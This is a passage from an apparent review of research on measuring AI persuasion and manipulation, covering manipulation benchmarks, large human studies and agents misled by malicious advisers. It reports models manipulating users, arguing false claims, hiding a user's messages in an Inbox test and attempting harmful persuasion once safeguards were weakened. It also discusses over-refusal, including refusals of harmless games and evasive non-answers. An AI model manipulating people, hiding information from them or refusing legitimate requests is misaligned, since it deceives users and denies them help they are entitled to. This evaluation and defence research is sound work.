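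The test set-up encourages some of this behaviour. The prompt calls the tested model a "dialogue-guiding AI", lists the user's vulnerabilities and gives the model a performance target that it must not mention. Before each reply, the model also has to write down how it will meet the target. The prompt contains no instruction to manipulate, but the set-up resembles a shop that tells its chatbot to sell the house brand and gives it a file on each customer's weaknesses. We need to know how models behave in that situation, though a chatbot answering an ordinary question is in a different one.

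The judge's instructions also push scores up, because they allow one extra empathetic sentence to count as manipulation if the model planned it, and they discourage giving a zero lightly. After adjustment for annotators' different scoring habits, the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.459 with people's, so they account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. Some of the mismatch comes from the annotators, whose own scores differed widely.

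Another result suggests that the judge sometimes penalises good behaviour. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for creating dependency and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point, but its score for feigned neutrality rose. The researchers suggest that this rise may reflect more cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. Scoring that presumes a hidden motive cannot easily distinguish real neutrality from feigned neutrality. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because all the models had the same prompts and the same judge.

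### What a refusal shows about judgement

A model could refuse to recruit for terrorists because it recognises the topic, regardless of the method of persuasion. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it can tell harmful persuasion from the legitimate kind. These four requests test whether a model is responding to the topic or the method.

| | Honest method | Manipulative method |
|---|---|---|
| **Good aim** | Tell a smoker his actual risks | Tell a smoker that his cough sounds like cancer, when it doesn't |
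| **Harmful aim** | Argue openly that a factory should dump its waste | Promise a recruit friends and money that he will never get |

A model that judges requests only by topic accepts any request on a harmless topic, even if the method is manipulative, and refuses any request on a harmful one. A model that judges only by method accepts honest persuasion and refuses manipulation, whatever the topic. APE compares harmless aims with harmful ones and does not score the method, so a model could get a perfect result by judging the topic alone. In PersuSafety's neutral tasks, models accepted a reasonable goal and then used guilt to reach it, as we would expect from a model that decides mainly by topic.

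Refusal rates in general also depend heavily on the subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models word their refusals, found that models did not comply with 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialised advice. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because bad advice is often less harmful than violence. The models' stated reasons could show what prompted their refusals, but 23% of the refusals included no reason. Most of the others appealed to ethics, and a stock sentence about ethics doesn't show that the model detected a particular trick.

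Some newer models do seem to refuse based on the method of persuasion. In tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, in which a model has to get its partner to say a codeword without noticing. The codeword is harmless, so the topic can't explain the refusals. The model wasn't refusing persuasion in general either, since it came first or second in four of five tests of rational persuasion. However, the game's instructions describe the trick openly, which makes it easier to recognise than a biased recommendation. Someone could also call the refusals excessive, since the model would only have tricked another model in a word game.

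Counting refusals can also miss a model that declines indirectly. When Dementaviciute and colleagues told models to argue for false factual claims, GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of supporting it. A simple count of refusals would make the model look compliant, and these paragraphs would not count as refusals under PersuSafety's strict definition either. APE handles such cases better because it counts attempts to persuade. When an APE prompt told Qwen3-32B to argue for a form of online exploitation, the model instead argued for studying offenders' methods to protect people, and the evaluator recorded no attempt.

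A model may also recognise harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that small chat models have distinct internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether they will refuse it, and that these signals are not always strongly correlated. If larger models work the same way, a model that fails to refuse may still have correctly judged the request to be harmful. The effect of the reasoning setting on Gemini 3 Pro would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a model that needs more reasoning to notice the harm.

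A test can detect excessive refusal only if it includes legitimate requests. DarkBench has no matched legitimate requests, and PersuSafety's published refusal results cover only the unethical tasks. APE includes harmless topics, which rules out blanket refusal as the reason for a low attempt rate. But its harmless topics, such as pizza, are easy to distinguish from harmful ones, such as mass murder, so it remains unclear how the same models respond to requests that are harder to tell apart.

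A better test of whether models decline to persuade harmfully could follow XSTest, a general safety test. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest as containing 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. In a version for persuasion, a safe prompt might ask for help convincing a father to stop taking sleeping pills that his doctor wants him off, and the matching unsafe prompt might ask for help convincing him to stop taking heart medicine that his doctor prescribed. The test should also count evasive answers as refusals, because a model that answers the sleeping pill request with general information on medication safety helps the father little more than one that refuses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does this for harmless requests in general, counting both direct and indirect refusals when it measures excessive caution.

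A refusal can protect people whether or not it reflects good judgement. If a model won't write the recruiter's message, the teenager never receives it. Dementaviciute and colleagues reason similarly when they score refusals as zero because this describes the model as deployed. For extreme topics, this is a convincing reason to set judgement aside. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a speech in favour of human trafficking, so refusing because of the topic does little harm, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can get attempts at harmful persuasion close to zero. The protection lasts only as long as the safeguards do, since GPT-4o attempted nearly every harmful topic after the researchers weakened its safeguards.

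The reply is much less convincing for everyday persuasion, where the topic doesn't show whether a request is harmful. A request to sell a sleep supplement looks the same whether the shop wants an honest advertisement or a misleading one, and refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest shops. Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, debate and bargaining, and concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. The main influence was the reward for manipulating in some settings and the difficulty of manipulating in others. To find out whether its chatbot will mislead customers, a shop would have to test it on selling, with the products and sales targets it will have in use.

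## Whether manipulation scores agree with each other and with effects on people

A developer releasing a general-purpose model cannot test every use, so it has to rely on a few tests to predict how the model will behave in other uses. To judge whether tests can do this, psychologists look for convergent validity, which means that people who score high on one test of a trait also score high on other tests of it. The same should hold for models. Agreement would not prove that the tests measure manipulation, because they could share a flaw, but if reliable tests disagree, they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

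Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

### Nine tests, fifteen models

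Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine adapted tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. The researchers also scored each model's capability using one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions.

| Test | The model's task | What the score records | Correlation with capability |
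|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a debatable claim | Change in the listener's stance | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify picking one of two debate arguments | Wins against an answer by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on people's judgements | 0.58 |
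| Benign Request | Win a reluctant listener over to a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | Dollars given, out of 100 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | How often the listener gives that answer | −0.57 |
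| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other models | How far the other two move towards it | Not calculated |

No two tests ranked the models in the same order, and seven models came first on at least one test. Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, leaving out Mislead Debate, which gave unstable results. With fifteen models, that correlation means a model's ranks on two tests typically differ by about five places, compared with about six if the rankings were random.

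Noise explains little of the weak correlation between tests. The researchers split each test's items into random halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models similarly. This measure of reliability ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for the eight tests they kept. Dividing the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise. This correction raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

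The limited agreement between scores was mostly about which models are weak. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten mostly small models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but the EU's code of practice and the companies' safety frameworks mainly cover frontier models.

Dementaviciute and colleagues class a test as manipulation if its goal requires manipulating the listener, and as rational persuasion otherwise. The first five tests in the table are rational persuasion and the other four are manipulation. The five rational persuasion tests agreed moderately with one another (0.56). The three reliable manipulation tests hardly agreed with one another (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06).

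This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only 56 ways to divide eight tests into groups of five and three, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). The researchers also tried 17 other groupings, such as by topic or by length of conversation, and the best of eighteen can easily show a large gap by chance. After they corrected for this, p rose to 0.39, and no other grouping remained significant. One classification is also debatable, because Benign Request counts as rational persuasion even though it offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies. Classifying it differently reduced the gap from 0.40 to between 0.19 and 0.39.

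The rational tests agreed with each other partly because their scores tracked general capability. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the capability ranking than to that of any other persuasion test. Its correlation with Reduce Meat was 0.56, but fell to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for capability. Both tests had mainly shown which models were more capable, so a developer who ran both might wrongly take the second as confirming the first.

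The rankings also depended on who was being persuaded. Reduce Meat uses two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. A single simulated person is therefore a poor substitute for the public, even within one test.

### The False Claim test

In False Claim, a model writes a paragraph for each of 120 questions and eleven persuasion strategies. More capable models scored lower, mainly because they declined more often. Counting both open refusals and paragraphs that corrected the claim, EXAONE 4.0.1 32B declined 12% of the time and Claude-Fable-5.1 declined 84%, the lowest and highest rates. The correlation between declining and the final score was −0.81, so the ranking mostly reflected how often each model complied.

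The researchers then rescored the test using only paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The models that declined most often tended to be the most persuasive when they tried. The test's average correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

The rescored figures may also be biased, because models chose which claims to argue for. If GPT-5.6-Sol mainly supported the claims that were hardest to disprove, its success rate would overstate its skill. GPT-4.1 mini both judged which paragraphs supported the claim and played the listener, so the filter may have favoured paragraphs that this model found convincing.

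Leaving out open refusals had a smaller effect across the tests as a whole, raising the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from one result, Claude-Fable-5.1's refusal to play MakeMeSay. But the researchers measured indirect refusals only for False Claim, so the full effect of unwillingness could be larger.

A manipulation score that counts refusals as zero measures the model as released, but a security team worried that someone might remove the safeguards needs a score that covers only the responses in which the model attempted manipulation.

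### Six settings that reward manipulation

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman and colleagues, examined how much models manipulate rather than how well they persuade. It compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers varied whether the system prompt forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the incentives were, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

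| Setting | What raises the score | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | The penalty for lying |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | What the jurors believed beforehand |
| Village | Keeping tokens instead of adding them to a shared pool | The wording of the prompt |
| Sales | Giving misleading or false answers to a buyer | The quality of the product |
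| Committee | Privately overrating a favoured candidate | The mix of candidates |
| Inbox | Hiding messages that the user wanted to see | The wording of the prompt |

The researchers ranked the six models in each setting by their scores when the prompt permitted manipulation. Across the ten possible pairs of the first five settings, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.055. Four pairs had negative correlations, and the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. With only six models, each pair's correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the individual figures mean little. The average is more informative, though the pairs are not independent because each setting appears in four of them.

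These figures underlie the conclusion that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but we would also expect them if the settings measured different things. Debate scores success at changing beliefs, while Sales scores the honesty of answers whether or not the buyer believes them. In Committee, the score comes from a private rating that the model gives before any discussion, when it has not yet influenced anyone. Keeping tokens in Village is selfish, but it is not in itself manipulation under any of the usual definitions. A fairer test of a stable tendency would count the same behaviour, such as false statements to another party, in every setting.

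The sixth setting, Inbox, supports the idea that the kind of task matters. After studying the first five settings, the researchers proposed that prompts and incentives matter most when a model misrepresents what it will do, and difficulty matters most when it misrepresents facts. They put Inbox in the first group and recorded their predictions before running it. The wording of the prompt had about six times as much effect as difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid messages, even when the prompt permitted it, but it ranked in the middle of the models tested in Debate, Sales and Committee, so someone who saw only its Inbox result would probably trust it too much in Sales.

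### Tactics and effects on 10,101 people

In all of these tests, the models try to influence other models or scripts. Akbulut and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro's effects on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view on a public policy, their preferred split of an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or their preference between two supplements.

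The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. One group talked to Gemini prompted to use manipulative tactics, another talked to Gemini given only a covert goal, and the third read a set of cards, without AI, that mostly argued for one side. Everyone gave a final view and could then act on it, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus or giving some of it up for a supplement trial. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

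Effects are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people in the group facing manipulative tactics strengthened their existing preference and 328 did not, for odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is 0.96 / 0.20, or about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same with Gemini as with the cards.

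| Outcome | Told to use tactics | Covert goal only | Significant difference between the prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened preference | 4.76 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Finance: switched preference | 3.44 | 3.05 | No |
| Finance: invested bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 | No |
| Policy: switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 | 1.25 | No |
| Policy: donated bonus | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
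| Health: strengthened preference | 1.04 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Health: switched preference | 1.42 | 0.79 | Yes |

On public policy, telling the model to manipulate raised its rate of manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts. Across all three domains, only three of twelve outcomes differed significantly. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful.

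That is correct, but the tactics may still have had an effect. The odds ratio was higher with the tactics for eleven of the twelve outcomes and equal for the other. The outcomes are not independent, since the same people supplied several of them, but we would expect this pattern if the tactics had a small effect that most of the individual comparisons were too small to detect. The comparison is also imperfect because only the prompt without tactics forbade deception.

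The weak results in health may be partly due to the cards the researchers compared Gemini with. They presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their preference, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards. The same model could therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on the comparison. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health.

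Gemini tended to be less successful in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more successful in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. The counts of these cues also came from the LLM judge that matched people's labels poorly on hard cases, and such errors would usually weaken any real association.

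Results also differed by country. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit to an action, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

Cue rates were much higher when simulated participants replaced the real ones, at 64.5% with the instruction to manipulate and 22.3% without it. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Tests that use only simulated listeners, such as the Attempt to Persuade Eval, may therefore poorly estimate how often a model would use the same tactics on people.

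### Why success does not show manipulation

The efficacy score counts people convinced by accurate facts the same as people who were tricked, so we need to know how a model persuaded people before we call it manipulative.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They told the models either to use one of eight strategies or simply to be as persuasive as they could. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Recasting the issue in moral terms did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average.

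Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Rational persuasion works by giving people evidence, but when the researchers checked 466,769 of the claims, they found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one method, a second model predicted how much each of at least twelve possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This procedure does not favour true claims over false ones, so it is the kind of careless selection that can count as manipulation under Klenk's account.

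None of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted is specifically about false statistics. A judge could flag a false statistic that exaggerated a danger or blamed a group unfairly, but not one that overstated how much money a policy would save. If false or selective facts account for much of the persuasion, a count of cues will miss them, which may be one reason why the counts predicted success so poorly.

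Testers could directly measure how much of a participant's shift in view depended on false claims. They would fact-check the conversation, tell the participant which claims were false, and ask for their view again. The part of the shift that disappeared would be a minimum estimate, because some people might keep a belief even after learning that the claims behind it were false.

### How persuasive current models are

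In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with skilled human persuaders. Several of the researchers belong to the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work. Participants discussed a UK policy by text without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers measured every effect against a neutral chat about something else.

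| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual in any of the groups did better than the AI's average.

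Much of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as little and as slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

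The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the claims are true, the first two are rational persuasion. The third relies on a mental shortcut, and using it on purpose would be manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. The data cannot show how much each contributes, so it is unclear how much of this very large effect is manipulation.

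### Beliefs, actions and time

An AI's effect on what people believe is also a poor guide to its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In their second experiment, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it raised signing was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment.

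Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The strategies' effects on signing differed so little that a correlation with their effects on opinions would have been hard to detect. However, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

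An evaluation that measures only beliefs could therefore miss a chatbot that pushes people to act on views they already hold. In the comparison with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus, and the model increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

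### Effects outside experiments

Researchers disagree about how well these results apply to ordinary life. The participants were paid, and the conversations with expert and AI persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much attention. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could not leave the browser window, so they couldn't look up a claim or ask a friend. The stakes were also low, and a person who will give away part of a £1 bonus may be much more careful with her savings.

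Both 2026 persuasion studies acknowledge the problem of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues add that, for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. They also point out that much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

There are reasons to expect larger effects too. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, and they may return to the same chatbot many times. These experiments measured the effects of only one or a few conversations, and nobody knows whether repetition would sustain the effects or add to them. Ethical limits also keep researchers from testing manipulation that could do serious harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects on petition signing comparable to those in earlier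 field studies of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, which suggests that effects of this size can occur outside a survey, although those field studies varied widely.

Much of the dispute depends on how many people each source of influence reaches. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to have a 14-minute conversation, and 1.9 points of the resulting change in opinion remain months later. The average shift across all voters is 0.019 points. Now suppose half of all voters already use a chatbot whose answers lean slightly to one side, and this moves each of them by a lasting 0.2 points. The average shift would be 0.1 points, about five times as large, even though the effect of any one conversation would be too small for most experiments to detect.

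## Telling good advice from bad when the model is the recipient

Language models receive persuasion as well as produce it, so they need vigilance, which is the ability to use good advice and discard bad advice. A vigilant listener considers whether a claim fits what she already knows and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

A test that only counts how often a model gives way to pressure does not separate vigilance from distrust. It would give a perfect score to an assistant that trusted no one, even though that assistant would ignore a pharmacist's warning that a supplement interacts with the user's heart medicine.

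Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoided this problem by challenging seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had got wrong. They measured how much more readily each model gave way when the user was right than when the user was wrong. Only the two GPT-6 models told the two cases apart well. When the user cited a source the model could not look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily, and four became worse at telling corrections from manipulation.

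A model can improve at resisting bad advice without ignoring good advice. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulated New York City with language models as its inhabitants. The agents resisted more than 90% of direct malicious suggestions in every version, and later generations also followed more of the helpful suggestions.

### Speakers with something to gain

A recommendation is weaker evidence when the person making it earns a commission. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models allow for this. In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained, then saw another player's estimate and could revise their own. Both models moved further towards the other player's estimate when they had supposedly spied on it than when the player had offered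 it as advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed for one.

The main experiment varied the speaker's motives in more detail. It paired each of four characters, some closer to the listener than others, with each of four incentives for making a recommendation. This gave 16 speakers in each of three settings: finance, property and medicine. The tested model rated how good the recommended option was after hearing from each speaker. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each character and how attractive each incentive was.

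The researchers compared the ratings with a rational model from psychology. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two gains:

speaker's reward = *b* × (listener's gain) + (1 − *b*) × (speaker's own gain)

Here *b* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). Suppose a supplement would leave the buyer £10 worse off and earn the recommender £30. For a close friend (*b* = 0.9), the reward for recommending it is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 30 = −6, so the friend would probably keep quiet. For a salesman (*b* = 0.5), it is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = +10, so he would probably recommend it. A rational listener would therefore treat a friend's recommendation as good evidence that a supplement is worth buying, and a salesman's as weak evidence, because he would probably recommend it even if it weren't.

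GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the rational model's predictions, and three other leading models of the time scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Models that reason before answering did worse, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the more common situation for an assistant.

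These correlations measure consistency, because the rational model started from each language model's own trust ratings. A language model that trusted swindlers and acted accordingly could have scored highly. That doesn't seem to have happened with the four leading models, whose ratings of the options also correlated with people's at 0.92 or higher.

Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated each product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. None of the correlations with the rational model exceeded 0.2, and several were close to zero.

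Part of this drop may have causes other than weaker vigilance. Every segment was a paid promotion, so the speakers' motives probably varied less than those of the 16 invented speakers. The models also rated each segment in a separate conversation, whereas they were shown the invented speakers one after another, which made the differences between speakers more noticeable. Finally, a real advertisement contains other information about the product, which a sensible listener would use but the rational model leaves out.

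However, the models also gave too little weight to motives. When the researchers added a sentence telling them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, though only to 0.31 at most. The models also did better on short segments than on long ones. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

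### A hidden adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on tasks in which bad advice leads to a bad action. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. They worked as agents, taking actions instead of only answering questions, in three environments that the researchers built mostly from real scams, viruses and security flaws. The table shows the average share of tasks the six models solved.

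| Environment | Number of tasks | Agent's aim | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | Follow links to a safe game download and avoid viruses | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online Commerce | 10 | Pick the best of four listings and avoid a scam | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code Merging | 10 | Accept the one code change out of four that safely fixes a flaw | 67% | 41% | 98% |
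| Average | | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

GPT-5 played the adviser, which knew the right answer and sent the agent one or two sentences before each decision. The agent's instructions described the message as a recommendation from another player, without saying what the adviser wanted. The malicious adviser had to give reasons, not just ask for trust. For example, when the agent was choosing a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro, the benevolent adviser recommended a car with documented repairs and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The malicious adviser praised the convertible as a rust-free car at half the price.

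Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. In Online Commerce, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random. Malicious advice hurt Gemini 3.6 Flash the least, lowering its success rate by 28 points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Flash the most, lowering it by 48. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3 points from benevolent advice, and in Online Commerce it did worse with a benevolent adviser than with none.

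The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% in Web Navigation, for example, is a difference of three tasks. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because malicious advice lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and environment. It also lowered the average score in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game that the researchers used as a further check, though only by 20 points.

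The agents could not know which kind of adviser they had, and trusting a stranger can be reasonable if most strangers are honest. From the average gains and losses, we calculate that listening as these models did would beat ignoring every adviser as long as fewer than about 33% of advisers were malicious (19.9 / (19.9 + 40.6)). But this counts every failed task equally, and installing a virus can do far more harm than missing a good download.

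To find out why the malicious advice worked, Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate the advised actions from −1, for an action completely against the aim, to 1, for the best possible step. The ratings averaged −0.473 for the malicious adviser's actions and +0.537 for the benevolent adviser's. The benevolent adviser's actions also had the higher average rating from each of the six models, and in each environment when the models' ratings were pooled. The researchers concluded that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser naively.

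The two sets of ratings overlap a good deal, which the averages don't show. If the sets were of similar size and the ratings roughly followed bell curves, the published test statistic implies that a random good action would be rated higher than a random bad one only about three times in four. The models were also much better at rating some kinds of action than others. They gave the right code change an average of +0.92, but the right link in Web Navigation only +0.05.

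### A remedy that tracks trust

Robinson and colleagues next built a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the adviser's argument away from the decision. At each step it makes three separate calls to the model:

1. One call reads the adviser's message and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the message.
3. A third chooses an action without seeing the message or the rating.

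The harness combines the results using λ, its current trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. It turns the rating *v* into the likelihood that a benevolent adviser would have given this advice, then applies Bayes' rule and moves λ part of the way towards the result:

*g* = (1 + *v*) / 2

*p* = *g*λ / (*g*λ + (1 − *g*)(1 − λ))

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*p* − λ)

If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

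Suppose τ is 0.7 and the adviser recommends a link that the model rates +0.8. Then *g* is 0.9, and because λ starts at 0.5, *p* is also 0.9. The new λ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.66. This is below τ, so the harness uses the model's own choice. The table continues the example with another good link and then a bad one.

| Rating of the advised link | *g* | *p* | λ before | λ after | Follow the advice? |
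|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.77 | Yes |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.49 | No |

An adviser has to earn trust before the harness follows its advice, and can lose that trust with one bad suggestion. An adviser who speaks only once has little chance to earn it. λ starts at 0.5, and a single positive rating *v* raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4. With τ at 0.7, the harness follows a first piece of advice only if the model rates it above about 0.89.

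The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. The last column below is the average success rate if half the advisers were malicious.

| | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
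| Adviser, no remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| Adviser and warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Adviser and harness | 67.0% | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The harness raised success by 36.4 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 17.2 under benevolent advice. It was much better than listening to the adviser without protection, but no better on average than ignoring the adviser. With the harness, success rates under the two kinds of advice were only about 7 points apart, compared with 60 without it, so neither kind had much effect on what the agents did.

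The warning raised scores by 18.1 points when the advice was malicious and lowered them by 15.6 when it was benevolent, so it mostly made the models more cautious. Basta and colleagues found much the same when they told models to change an answer only if a re-check or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily the models changed their answers, and only one of the seven models got better at telling good advice from bad.

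The harness makes better use of the ratings in Online Commerce and Code Merging, where the agent makes a single choice, when τ is set to 0.5. The agent then follows any advice that the model rates above zero. Averaged over both kinds of adviser, agents solved about 77% of these tasks with this setting, compared with 67% alone and 63% with an adviser and no remedy. This is good evidence that agents could use the ratings to decide which advice to follow. The same setting did badly in Web Navigation, where agents solved 46% of tasks with a malicious adviser and 33% with a benevolent one, because the models rated many good links below zero.

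### Professors, dogs and malicious actors

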